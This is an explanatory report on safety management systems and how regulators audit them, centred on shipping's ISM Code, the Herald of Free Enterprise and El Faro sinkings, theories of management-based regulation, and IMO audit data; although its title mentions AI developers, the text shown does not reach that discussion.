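# Safety management systems under regulatory audit: how they are designed, why they fail, and what this means for AI developers' safety frameworks

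## What is a safety management system, and who checks it?

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of written responsibilities, procedures, risk assessments, checks and reviews that a company uses to manage the safety of its dangerous operations. Airlines, shipping companies, oil and gas producers, chemical plants and nuclear operators have them, usually because the law requires it. The company writes and runs the system itself. A regulator, or a private body acting on its behalf, periodically checks whether the system meets the rules and whether employees follow it. This check is usually called an audit.

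An older way of regulating is still used alongside this one. In shipping, for example, the state specifies a ship's lifeboats and bulkheads and sends a surveyor to inspect them. A disaster on a ferry whose equipment was in working order did much to show why this approach might not be enough.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British roll-on/roll-off ferry (vehicles drive on at one end and off at the other), left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water ran onto the vehicle deck and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. The official accident page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193. The formal investigation under Mr Justice Sheen, which reported in September 1987, had confirmed 188 deaths.

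The doors worked, but the crewman who was supposed to close them was asleep in his cabin, and the officer responsible for checking had left the deck without seeing them shut. The master could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light to show their position. The company's standing orders allowed him to assume the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did. Sheen blamed the men on board, but he found that the underlying faults lay with managers and directors ashore, who had not properly understood that the safe running of the ships was their responsibility. Masters in the fleet had asked for indicator lights on the bridge, and managers had dismissed the request.

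Concern about poor management in shipping was already growing by then. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSIS 2 International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships*, the British shipping regulator's instructions to its auditors, describes the sinking as a catalyst for reform but not its only cause. It also repeats an estimate that human error accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of accidents at sea, without citing a source. "Human error" is a loose term, since on the Herald it would cover both the sleeping crewman and the refusal to fit a light.

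Britain acted first, requiring the owners of certain passenger ships from 1988 to put on board an operations book with instructions for running the ship safely, and to nominate a person ashore to make sure that crews could and did follow it. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, included both ideas in its International Safety Management Code of 1993. The code became mandatory in 1998 or 2002, depending on the type of ship. After another ferry, the Estonia, sank in 1994, the European Union brought the date forward to July 1996 for passenger ferries like the Herald on regular services to its ports.

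### What the system contains

The shipping code defines an SMS broadly, as a structured and documented system that enables a company's personnel to carry out its safety and environmental policy. Aviation regulators are more explicit about its parts. The American rule for airlines, known as Part 5, describes a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk" with four components: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. The rule follows the international standard, Annex 19 of the International Civil Aviation Organization. *Survey of Performance-Based and Risk-Based Oversight Strategies and Methods* (Gilbert, Lamont and Bell, 2025), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes each component.

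Safety policy is the part that management signs. In it, the company sets measurable safety objectives, assigns duties, tells employees how to report a concern and what conduct will lead to discipline, and specifies who is in charge in an emergency.

Risk management is forward-looking. An airline must do it when it introduces a new system, changes an existing one or writes a new operating procedure, and when its monitoring finds a hazard or an ineffective safeguard. Staff describe the system, look for what could go wrong, and typically estimate how severe and how likely each outcome would be. They compare the result with the company's standard for acceptable risk and add controls if the risk is too high. Gilbert and colleagues observe that Part 5 leaves the airline to decide what level of risk is acceptable and gives no guidance on how to do so. The rule also does not explicitly require anyone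 to consider whether a new control creates risks of its own.

In assurance, the company checks whether its controls work as expected. It uses monitoring data, audits, investigations of accidents and incidents, and a confidential channel for employees to report hazards. Staff compare the observed safety record with the one they predicted. The last component, promotion, consists of training and communication. People learn their duties under the system, hear about hazards that others have found, and are told why procedures change.

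Managers often describe the same activity as a cycle, plan-do-check-act, which comes from quality control in manufacturing. A company plans by finding hazards and writing procedures, does the work according to them, checks the work and its results against the plan, and acts on the differences by changing the procedure, the equipment or the staffing. It then repeats the cycle. Aviation's four components fit these stages only roughly. Policy and risk management belong mostly to planning, assurance belongs mostly to checking, and training supports every stage. The cycle is useful mainly because it makes acting on the results an explicit step, since a company can write procedures and check them for years without changing anything.

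### Who the parties are

The operator is the company that runs the ship, aircraft or plant, and it is not always the owner. Under the shipping code, whoever has taken over the ship's operation is responsible, and this may be a hired management firm.

At an airline, one accountable executive signs the safety policy, answers for the company's safety performance and controls its money and staff. Because the same person answers for safety and controls the budget, nobody can blame a missing indicator light on another department's spending limits. The executive may have any number of duties besides safety.

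An internal safety officer does the day-to-day checking. In shipping, this is the designated person ashore, who monitors the safety of each ship, receives its reports and must have direct access to the highest level of management. The designated person may also organise the internal audits, but managers remain responsible for making the system work. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency suggests that its auditors read the designated person's correspondence with the board and look at the safety training budget to judge whether the post has any influence.

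The regulator is the public authority that enforces the rules. For a ship, that is the administration of the country whose flag it flies; for an American airline, it is the Federal Aviation Administration. A regulator can hand some of its checks to a delegated body, which is a private organisation or, in some industries, a unit inside the regulated company. The shipping code allows flag states to use outside organisations that they have recognised for the purpose. Britain does most of this work itself. It may delegate the audit of a company's office if British ships are a small part of a fleet under several flags, but never if the company runs passenger ships.

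### One procedure, followed through

Closing a ferry's bow doors is a small enough task to trace through the whole safety management system and the checks on it. The example below uses an imaginary ferry company but the real shipping code, as the Maritime and Coastguard Agency applies it.

The company first has to notice the hazard. It must assess all identified risks to its ships and crews and provide safeguards, so somebody in the office, preferably with a master and a deck officer, writes down that a ferry under way with open doors can flood and capsize within minutes. They then ask how that could happen. A crewman might not turn up, a lock might jam, or the officers on the bridge might assume the doors are shut. The requirement covers only identified risks, so a hazard that nobody thinks of at this stage gets no procedure, and an auditor who checks procedures may well miss it too.

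The company then needs a procedure. The code requires instructions for key shipboard operations, with each task assigned to qualified people, and the agency lists preparation for sea among the operations that a company should document. A sensible procedure might require a named crewman to close and lock the doors, an officer to look at them and report to the bridge, and the master to stay at the berth until that report arrives. On the Herald, by contrast, the master could assume the ship was ready if he heard nothing. The company should probably also list the doors, locks and indicator lights as critical equipment, meaning equipment whose sudden failure could create a hazardous situation. It would then have to take specific measures to keep them reliable.

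Each departure leaves a record, such as a log entry with the time and the officer's name. Auditors work from objective evidence, which the code defines as verifiable information, records or statements of fact based on observation, measurement or test. A log entry counts as objective evidence, but an officer can sign for doors he has not looked at, and the entry will look the same as if he had.

The company must carry out an internal audit, both ashore and on board, at least every twelve months, or every fifteen in exceptional circumstances. An auditor who does not work in the area reads the door procedure and a few weeks of log entries, and asks the crewman what he does if the officer fails to appear. The code makes an allowance for small companies, which may have nobody independent to send.

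The regulator's auditor carries out the external audit after the internal one and reads the internal results too. The company pays for the external audit by the hour. The auditor judges whether the company's safety work matches its plans, whether it carries them out effectively, and whether the plans suit the aims of the code. For the doors, the auditor must check whether officers make the report, whether the master waits for it, and whether the ship would be safe if they always did so. The agency wants auditors to watch the work where practicable, including the bridge checks before departure and securing the ship for sea. It generally expects a first or renewal audit of a passenger ship to take 16 to 48 hours. That is too short to check everything on a ferry, so auditors take samples. They must tell the company at both the opening and closing meetings that a clean result in one area does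 not prove that nothing is wrong there.

Suppose the auditor samples thirty departures and finds no door report for four of them. This is a non-conformity, which means there is objective evidence that the company has not met a requirement of the code or of its own system. The auditor might record a lesser matter, such as a log form with no space for the time of the report, as an observation, and the company need not show that it has acted on it. If the crew had stopped making the report altogether, the auditor could record a major non-conformity. That category covers serious threats to people, the ship or the environment that need immediate action, and also failure to implement a requirement effectively and systematically. The ship cannot sail until the company has done enough for the auditor to downgrade the finding, and another audit must follow within three months.

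The company then proposes a corrective action and must name both the root cause and the remedy. The remedy depends largely on how far up the company managers are willing to look for the cause. If they conclude that the officer forgot, they will propose a reminder, but if they find that the officer has only ten minutes to load the last lorries, see the doors locked and reach the bridge, the remedy is a later sailing time or an extra worker, either of which costs money. The company has at most three months to complete the action. Auditors do not normally return before closing a finding. They accept written notice from the designated person, with evidence where possible, and may verify the change at a later audit or inspection. When a company cannot finish in three months, the agency's instructions are to close the note and raise a new one, so a count of closed notes will overstate the number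 of problems fixed.

The last step is the management review, where the company's managers assess the whole system using audit findings, accident and near-miss reports, and complaints. If door reports are missing on one ship, the crew may be careless, but if they are missing on five, the likely cause is the timetable or a procedure that nobody can follow in the time available. The managers should keep minutes and assign each action to someone suitable. If the Herald's owners had worked this way, the managers could have considered the masters' request for indicator lights at such a meeting. They might still have said no, but the minutes would have shown who refused and when.

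### Inspections and safety cases

An inspection examines equipment, work or people directly, while an audit examines the system that is supposed to keep them in order. The British government was already inspecting ships when the Herald sank. In July 1988, the transport minister David Mitchell said in a written answer to a parliamentary question about ferry safety that surveyors would continue to survey every British passenger ship annually and make general inspections at random (Hansard, 1988).

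A surveyor on the vehicle deck can see that a door seal has worn through. An auditor asks whether the company would have found the worn seal by itself and how long it would have taken to replace it. A ship can do well on one check and badly on the other. The doors may be shut and sound on the day of a visit even though the crew seldom reports their condition, and a well-run ship may have a worn seal for which the engineer has already ordered the part. In practice, the two checks overlap. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency normally carries out a general inspection alongside its audit of a ship. Its auditors are also supposed to watch an emergency drill, though they can waive this for a passenger ship with evidence of a drill in the past year.

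A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation or system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British law requires one for offshore oil and gas installations, among others. A ferry's safety case would have to argue that the ship, with its particular doors, is safe enough to carry passengers on its route. The evidence would include calculations of how much water on the vehicle deck the ship could survive, test results for the locks, and an account of what happens if an indicator light fails. It would also include the company's SMS, because the calculations hold only if the crew keeps closing the doors.

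## Why do regulators let operators write their own safety rules?

Shipping adopted the idea in the 1990s, but the argument for it is older and comes from factories. In May 1970 the British government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the state-owned coal board, to review the law on safety at work. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Who reads the Robens Report and who will write the next one?* (2018) quotes the first page of the committee's 1972 report, which put Britain's annual toll at about 1,000 people killed at work, about half a million injured, and 23 million working days lost. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) explains that officials at first wanted only to revise and consolidate the law, but the review grew into a re-examination of the state's whole role.

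### The Robens report

The committee counted nine main groups of British safety statutes, with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and concluded that there was "too much law of the wrong type", as History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* recounts. It thought much of the detail had little to do with the real causes of accidents. Regulations for factories, offices and shops also took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. At that pace, inspectors would often be enforcing rules for machinery that factories had already replaced.

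The volume of law also put people off. In the House of Lords debate *Safety and Health at Work*, recorded in Hansard, one speaker complained that hardly any layman could claim to understand the system, although safety depended on workers and managers getting personally involved.

The Robens committee concluded that there were "severe practical limits" to what outside agencies could achieve by regulation, and that Britain needed "a more effectively self-regulating system". *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018), a lawyer's letter to a parliamentary committee in Queensland, quotes the passage. The Robens committee still wanted the state involved, and proposed a national authority with a single inspectorate. Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act two years later, and *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) describes industry self-regulation as the ideal behind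 it. The committee's terms of reference excluded transport workers during transport operations, so its review did not cover a seaman closing a ferry's bow doors.

One MP said in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1973) that anyone who had worked in a steelworks for a fortnight could have given the committee its diagnosis in ten minutes. Other critics thought the diagnosis was wrong. According to HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022), the writer Patrick Kinnersly called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everyone pulled together, and Robert Baldwin, in *Rules and Government*, accused the committee of a "distorted" view of rules and enforcement.

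Kinnersly's complaint matters most where safety costs money. An employer and a machine operator both want to avoid a severed hand, but only the employer pays for the guard and the slower output. The committee's evidence also supports its criticism of the old system more strongly than its case for self-regulation. Slow, bloated rules could equally justify drafting better ones or hiring more inspectors.

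### When it makes sense to require a plan

Two Harvard scholars later tried to work out more exactly when a regulator should take this route. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a company's activity into planning, acting and outputs, where outputs include harms such as injuries and pollution. A regulator can intervene at any stage:

- **Technology-based regulation** applies to acting. The regulator specifies the equipment or the method.
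- **Performance-based regulation** applies to outputs. The regulator sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and the company decides how to achieve it.
- **Management-based regulation** applies to planning. The company must analyse its hazards and write its own procedures for controlling them. Usually it must also monitor how well they work.

The choice depends on what the regulator can easily find out. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can identify a good piece of equipment once and require it everywhere. If it can measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it, it can set a limit and leave the rest to the company. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when results are hard to measure and companies either differ widely or change quickly.

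Food processing is their clearest example. American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. A uniform technical rule would not work well either, because plants differ. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that no two juice processors have the same ingredients, technique and premises, even when their products are comparable. Regulators therefore require each company to find the points in its own process where contamination could occur, set limits for them and keep records.

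Major accidents are even harder to measure because they are rare. A regulator cannot tell from ten years without a capsize whether a ferry company is careful or lucky.

The argument for letting operators write their own rules is largely one of elimination. Coglianese and Lazer recommend requiring plans, "if nowhere else", where the other two kinds of rule are not feasible. They also list advantages: companies know their own operations best, may find cheaper solutions, and may follow rules more willingly if they wrote them. The last is plausible, but they take it from earlier writers and do not test it.

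### Why a company may plan and then do nothing

A plan protects people only if the company carries it out. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show when a company will do so. Planning costs the company *C*. Before planning, it knows only the expected payoff from carrying out the plan, *E(M)*. Once it has a plan, it learns the actual payoff, *M*, which is negative if the measures cost more than they save. Without a regulator, the company plans if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* is greater than zero.

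The regulator can penalize companies for failing to plan and for failing to carry out the plans they make. The expected penalty is roughly the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a large fine that nobody expects to pay has little effect. If carrying out its plan would cause a company a loss, the company will do it only if the expected penalty for ignoring the plan is larger than that loss.

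Sometimes a company would both plan and carry out the plan voluntarily, and the regulator can leave it alone. Sometimes a company expects planning to waste money, but it turns out to pay for itself, so the regulator need only require the plan. Massachusetts did this with a law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to make them. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the figure includes facilities that carried out only a few of their projects, and companies were free to skip any project that would have cost them money.

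A harder case is a company that plans willingly and then discovers that the measures are expensive. Forcing it to act on whatever it finds can discourage it from looking. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a company sees a 10 per cent chance that a study will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to it on average, so it will go ahead if the study costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million on it. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off without the study. A ferry owner might avoid a study for the same reason if it could lead to new barriers across the vehicle deck and less room for lorries.

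Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably a company that wants neither to plan nor to act. The regulator then has to enforce both. If it checks only the plans, companies will write good ones and leave the costly parts undone. They will write plans that are cheap to carry out if the regulator checks only whether they follow them.

### Four ways to regulate a bow door

Fifteen years later, the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) refined the classification. Coglianese was one of the fourteen members of the US National Academies committee behind the report, so it develops his framework more than it independently checks it. The report classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they target one contributor to an accident (micro) or the accident as a whole (macro). Requirements for a safety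 management system are macro-means rules, because the company must take prescribed management steps directed at its overall risk.

The committee wanted new names partly because the old ones had misled people. The American pipeline regulator called its management rules "performance-based", and many committee members at first took this to mean that companies had to achieve some level of safety. The rules did not require this, and a company can comply fully with a rule of this kind and still have an accident.

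The ferry's bow doors can illustrate all four types. The rules in this table are invented.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Fit a light on the bridge that shows whether the bow doors are shut. | The closed doors must keep out water at a set pressure in a test. |
| **Macro** | Study how the ship could flood or capsize, write procedures to prevent it, check that crews follow them, and revise them. | Do not let the ship capsize. The owner pays damages and penalties if it does. |

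An inspector can check the light in a minute, and the owner knows exactly what to buy. But the rule doesn't cover side doors or badly stowed cargo, and it may keep an owner from using something better than a light.

The pressure test lets the owner choose the seals and locks. It would not have saved the Herald of Free Enterprise, whose doors worked but were left open. A more relevant micro-ends rule would be that no ferry may leave its berth with the doors open, but enforcing it would require somebody to watch every departure.

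The macro-means rule could cover the doors, the cargo and the pressure to leave on time, without the regulator having to know the ship. But the rule is then only as good as the company's study of its risks, and small companies may lack the staff to do one properly. The Transportation Research Board acknowledges that such rules rest on the assumption that steady attention to risk makes disasters less likely, even if nobody can prove it in a given industry. (A later section looks at the statistical tests.)

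Liability for a capsize directly targets the outcome everyone wants to prevent, but it takes effect only after people have drowned. An owner may also believe that a capsize will never happen, or count on insurance and bankruptcy to limit what it would have to pay.

Regulators can combine these rules, for example by requiring both a light on the bridge and a study of the ship's hazards. Regulators combined such rules in the pipeline and offshore industries that the committee studied.

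### Enforced self-regulation

Companies may be reluctant to plan or to act, so much depends on what happens when they don't. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite addressed this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They developed enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite had proposed ten years earlier and which Coglianese and Lazer say resembles their own category. Each company writes rules to suit its own operations, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's own compliance staff do most of the daily enforcement, but once the regulator has approved the rules, breaking them is an offence that the state can punish. This is the main difference from voluntary self-regulation, where a company that breaks its own rules commits no offence by doing so.

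Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed that penalties should escalate. A regulator begins with persuasion, moves on to warnings and fines if the company does not respond, and keeps prosecution and the loss of a licence for the worst cases. They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. Companies get advice if they want to cooperate, and know that harsher penalties will follow if they stall.

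The Robens committee had already recognised that regulators need an enforcement power between advice and a criminal trial. In the passages Payne quotes, it reported that inspectors valued the threat of prosecution, but that prosecuting was a slow way to get a known danger fixed and the penalties were too small to have much effect on large firms. It recommended keeping criminal proceedings for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences. For other cases, it proposed notices that would let inspectors demand improvements or prohibit an activity.

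Escalation works only if the company believes that the regulator will notice a violation and is willing to impose its harshest penalty. A threat to withdraw a licence is less credible when the company runs the only ferry to an island. Violations can also be hard to notice, because the company wrote the plan and keeps the records.

### Can the regulator judge what it could not write?

The regulator asks the company for a plan because the company knows more about its own hazards. For the same reason, the regulator may not be able to tell whether the plan is any good. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only an insider would spot are also the ones a company can most easily leave out. If a ferry's engineer knows that a door lock jams in cold weather, and a new lock is expensive, the company has little to gain by reporting this to an auditor who would never have found it.

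Early experience with the American food rules suggests the problem is real. Coglianese and Lazer cite reviews by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which found that FDA inspectors visited fish processors once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply.

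The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its safety plan, not whether the plan was well designed. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the company's hazard analysis was incomplete. The sample was less than 1 per cent of plants and may not be typical. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans they were responsible for could take up to five more years.

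One reply is that judging a plan takes less knowledge than writing it. A regulator can ask whether the company hired qualified people and seriously studied what could go wrong. Coglianese and Lazer think these checks may be enough when the company gains from acting on what it finds. They are less reassuring when safety is expensive, because a company can hire excellent engineers and still ignore the problem that would cost the most to fix.

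The regulator can also try to learn what insiders know by punishing false records, protecting whistleblowers and taking some measurements itself. The engineer who knows about the lock may talk if he won't lose his job for it. The Transportation Research Board suggests that regulators and industry also collect data on near misses, but warns that these may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as a legal standard.

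Other remedies are expensive or reduce flexibility. Canada required fish processors to get their plans approved in advance, but the FDA had too few staff to do the same. Private auditors can supply expertise, but they have a reason to be lenient if the companies they audit choose and pay them. More detailed planning requirements are easier to enforce, but a regulator that keeps adding detail will end up with the kind of rulebook Robens complained about.

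The best defence of management-based regulation is probably that a regulator's ignorance weakens the alternatives too. A regulator who cannot tell that a ferry company's analysis omits a hazard is unlikely to have written a rule against it. This defence does not apply to hazards the regulator already understands. After the Herald capsized, it was clear that a master needs to know whether the bow doors are shut, and compliance with a rule requiring an indicator light on the bridge is much easier to check than a company's analysis of its own risks.

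## How does shipping certify its safety systems, and what do the audits find?

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code relies mainly on companies' analyses of their own risks, which are harder to check than a light on the bridge. It covers passenger ships, and cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more, on international voyages. Auditors make well over ten thousand visits a year under the Code and sort their findings under the same headings everywhere, so it is possible to compare auditors with one another and their findings with what investigators discover after accidents.

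### The manual and the two certificates

The company sets out its system in a manual, and each ship carries the parts that apply to it. The Code lists the subjects but leaves most of the contents to the company. For example, it does not say how strong the wind must be before a ferry stays in port, so a ferry company has to decide that and write it down.

The designated person ashore, who has direct access to top management, and the ship's master are supposed to keep commercial pressure from overriding the manual. The company must state in its manual that the master has overriding authority to make decisions about safety and pollution, and may ask the company for help. If a lock on a ferry's bow doors jams before departure, for example, the master can keep the ship at the berth even if the office wants it to sail.

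An auditor first visits the company's office. If the system meets the Code, the company receives a Document of Compliance for the types of ship it runs. An auditor then goes on board each ship, which receives a Safety Management Certificate if the company and the crew are following the system. Both certificates last up to five years. To keep them, the company has to pass an audit of its office every year and an audit of each ship about halfway through the period. Including renewals, auditors visit the office five times and each ship twice in five years.

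If the flag state withdraws the company's certificate, the ships that depend on it also lose theirs. The threat of withdrawal is therefore probably hard to use against a company when only one of its forty ships is bad.

Companies and ships can start on interim certificates, because nobody can audit how well a crew follows a system it has not yet used. These last up to a year for a company and normally six months for a ship.

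### Who does the checking, and who pays

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) wrote the Code, but flag states enforce it. Most of them delegate the audits, according to IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), though Britain, as described earlier, does most of its own. Flag states delegate mainly to classification societies, private organisations that write technical standards for hulls and machinery and survey ships against them.

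The company that runs the ship pays the classification society for the audit. Often the same society has already approved the hull and the engines. A port inspector interviewed for the study said the society may also have helped develop the safety system it later audits. Using the societies is practical because they have surveyors in ports all over the world. An official from one large flag state said the government could never follow up its whole fleet without them.

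The last check is port state control, under which a country can inspect foreign ships that call at its ports, whatever certificates they carry. Its inspectors can record deficiencies and detain a ship until the crew or the company has dealt with them. Neighbouring countries coordinate inspections through regional agreements. Under the Tokyo Memorandum of Understanding, which covers Asia and the Pacific, 22 authorities carry out about 30,000 inspections in a normal year. An inspector spends a few hours on the ship and does not visit the company's office.

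### What the auditors record

IMO's secretariat commissioned the study from four experts, led by Michelle Grech of the Australian Maritime Safety Authority. They started from the existing literature, which disagreed about the Code's effects; most studies could not show what it had achieved. (A later section covers accident rates.) They collected audit results for 2019 to 2023 from six classification societies and one flag state, and Tokyo inspection records for 2013 to 2023. They analysed 65 accident reports and interviewed 30 of the 51 organisations they invited, including ten shipping companies and seven flag states. They also read comments from 273 seafarers, nearly all officers, on which parts of the Code needed improvement.

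Five of the societies and the flag state supplied enough data to show how often an audit produced at least one non-conformity:

| Auditing body | Company audits | With non-conformities | Ship audits | With non-conformities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 3,980 | 9.1% | 18,800 | 9.2% |
| Society B | 895 | 50.1% | 7,715 | 45.8% |
| Society C | 3,585 | 19.2% | 14,641 | 22.5% |
| Society D | 2,617 | 21.4% | 8,090 | 20.3% |
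| Society F | 5,063 | 26.1% | 21,696 | 24.2% |
| Flag state | 1,794 | 30.2% | 5,579 | 25.1% |

Society A audited more than twice as many ships as society B but found non-conformities on half as many ships. The flag state's figures come from eight societies working for it and may overlap with the rows above.

Society A may report fewer non-conformities because it has better-run customers, not because it is lenient. The societies may also classify their findings differently. The panel counted non-conformities but not the lesser findings called observations, so a society that records a missing signature as an observation will look more lenient than one that records it as a non-conformity. Port inspection results for each society's ships could help explain the difference, but the panel could not match the records because most of the data lacked the ships' identification numbers. Still, a fivefold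 difference is large for bodies applying the same code, and most of the groups interviewed complained that auditors were inconsistent.

Few non-conformities are graded as major. Among the five societies that separated major non-conformities from the rest, 1,499 of 25,166 on ships were major, or about 6 per cent. For companies, 150 of 5,652 were major, or under 3 per cent. One flag state official told the panel, "I have yet to see an RO raising a major" (an RO, or recognised organisation, is a body that audits for a flag state). Societies do raise them, but perhaps not often enough for every official to have seen one.

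Auditors find more problems with maintenance than with anything else. It accounts for 32 per cent of the societies' findings on ships and 22 per cent of those on companies. Shipboard operations come second on ships, at 16 per cent. The high share for maintenance is not surprising, since an auditor can compare the maintenance schedule with the record of work done and then inspect the equipment.

The five societies recorded only 53 non-conformities about the designated person in company audits and 57 in ship audits, which is 0.9 and 0.2 per cent of the totals. The section of the Code on the master's responsibility and authority accounts for a little over 2 per cent of each total. Three societies gave more detail. Of their 233 findings on ships under that section, 221 concerned how the company had defined and documented the master's responsibilities, and only five concerned the master's overriding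 authority. Their company audits produced no findings about that authority.

People in the industry described both posts as weak. Interviewees told IMO's panel that designated persons had too much work and too little training or authority, and one seafarer called the position "relatively toothless". Another wrote that the master's authority existed only on paper and that the manager ashore was really steering the ship. The panel thought that audits would probably have trouble detecting this. An auditor can check that the manual gives the master overriding authority, but to learn whether he can use it, the auditor would have to know how the office responded when he wanted, for example, to stay in port.

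The contrast is less stark than it looks, however, because only seven of the 273 seafarers raised the master's authority and only seven raised the designated person. That is about 2.6 per cent each, close to the share of audit findings about the master. The survey question was open, so seafarers who wrote about paperwork may also have had doubts about the designated person. But the evidence that these posts are weak is a fairly small number of opinions, and nobody has measured how often masters give way.

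The evidence on crew numbers is stronger. Every group interviewed said that the official minimum crew was in many cases too small to run a ship safely, and 37 seafarers made similar complaints. Yet in the detailed data from three societies, only 1.4 per cent of the findings on ships concerned appropriate manning. The way minimum crews are set and checked helps to explain the low figure. The company proposes a minimum crew to the flag state, which rarely challenges it, according to one society. A port inspector then compares the people on board with the number on the flag state's document. The company, the flag state and the port may therefore all handle the number without anyone checking whether that many people can do the work.

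Some of the missing findings about crew shortages may have been recorded as maintenance failures. At a workshop that IMO helped to organise in July 2024, all 30 participants agreed that general cargo ships struggle to maintain their equipment because they have too few crew. An auditor who finds an overdue pump repair will probably record a maintenance failure, and can close the finding once the company repairs the pump. If the company doesn't add crew, the auditor will find another overdue repair next time.

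### What investigators found after accidents

Accident investigators have more time than auditors and know where to look. The panel studied 65 investigation reports on accidents since 2010, including fires, collisions, groundings and falls overboard, and counted the safety management system as a contributing factor in 53 of them.

The four-in-five figure applies to the reports the panel selected, not to accidents in general. The panel found 62 of them by searching IMO's casualty database for "International Safety Management" or "Safety Management System", and added three later. Accidents whose reports didn't mention the safety system therefore had little chance of being included. The panel also counted generously. In one case it answered yes although the investigators had written that the weaknesses in the system were not specifically relevant to the event. In another, the failure concerned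 the rescue, not the accident itself.

In 26 reports, individuals had not followed written procedures. Risk assessment was lacking in 22, and in 11 there was no written procedure where the panel thought there should have been one. (A report could fall into more than one group.) In one case, the risk assessments for different jobs were nearly identical. In another, the officers logged every day that an alarm meant to detect a sleeping or absent watchkeeper was in use, but its key was left in the switch, so anyone could turn it off. The investigators suspected that the log was only a formality.

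The panel's analysts also asked whether somebody could have found the deficiency before the accident. Of 65 reports, they answered yes for 37 and maybe or probably for 13. Some of these judgements are convincing. One ship's rules barred passengers from the vehicle deck, but lorry drivers were sleeping in their cabs there, and anyone who walked round the deck at night could have found them. The officers with the alarm key would also have been fairly easy to catch if an auditor had asked to see it. The analysts saw little chance of foreseeing that an officer would fail to call the master after a collision.

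However, the panel made these judgements with the accident report in front of them, whereas an auditor boarding a ship with hundreds of procedures does not know which one will matter. The panel did not look at similar ships that had no accident, so it cannot say how many of them also had copied risk assessments. Two analysts shared the work to limit bias, but the case list credits each verdict to one person, and the panel acknowledged that someone with a different background might have judged differently. The question was also broadly worded, referring to an "inspection", and some of the answers depend on checks that an ordinary audit may leave out, such as making the crew perform a fire drill. The figure of 50 is best read as an estimate of what a thorough visit might have found if the auditor had picked the right things to examine.

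In at least two of the cases, the accident happened after the problem had been found. A flag state's inspection had reported many maintenance faults on one ship before it caught fire. In the other case, a container crushed a crew member in the company's fourth accident in less than a year. The investigators thought the company would probably have corrected its risk assessments in time if it had given them a higher priority and if Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency had managed its audits and follow-up more effectively. The agency does most of its audits itself, so paying private societies to do audits cannot be the only cause of failure.

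### The loss of El Faro

El Faro, a 40-year-old American cargo ship, was on a regular run from Jacksonville, Florida, to Puerto Rico when it sailed into Hurricane Joaquin and sank near the Bahamas on 1 October 2015. All 33 people on board died. The company and the ship both held certificates under the ISM Code.

In its 2017 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, put the captain's decisions first among the causes. He had done too little to avoid the storm, relied on old weather information when newer forecasts were available, and called the crew to their emergency stations too late. The board also named poor oversight by the operator, TOTE, and an inadequate safety management system as contributing causes ashore.

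The system did not give the officers the procedures they needed for heavy weather, keeping the ship watertight, or an emergency in a storm. Nobody in the office was tracking the ship's position relative to the hurricane. TOTE regarded the route as the captain's decision. Seafarers complain that managers override captains, but here the captain's authority seems to have given managers a reason not to check the route. The officers on board suggested safer courses, but the captain did not take them. When he telephoned the designated person on the last morning, he reached voicemail and then an answering service, whose operator took down his details before putting him through.

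Water had entered a cargo hold through a small hatch that the crew did not know was open. The board's recommendations included indicators on the bridge to show whether such hatches and doors were shut. The masters of the Herald of Free Enterprise's fleet had asked for much the same thing thirty years earlier.

The board also criticised the way the government inspected the ship. El Faro belonged to the Coast Guard's Alternate Compliance Program, in which a classification society, in this case the American Bureau of Shipping, does much of the inspection that the Coast Guard would otherwise do. The board concluded that the programme was not effective, because many ships in it did not meet the required safety standards. Port state control could not make up for this, since the ship sailed between American ports and foreign inspectors had no reason to board it.

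Although a better audit would not have made the captain turn south, a missing procedure for heavy weather is among the easier things for an auditor to find. The auditor only has to read the manual and recognize that a ship on the Puerto Rico run will eventually meet a hurricane.

### Why problems get through

Half of the groups that IMO's panel interviewed said certification was effective and audits were generally useful. Most thought the Code had raised safety standards. One company said the Code's main benefit was that somebody finally audits the managers, who have more influence over a ship's safety than anyone else. The complaints are mainly about how the delegated bodies carry out audits and certification.

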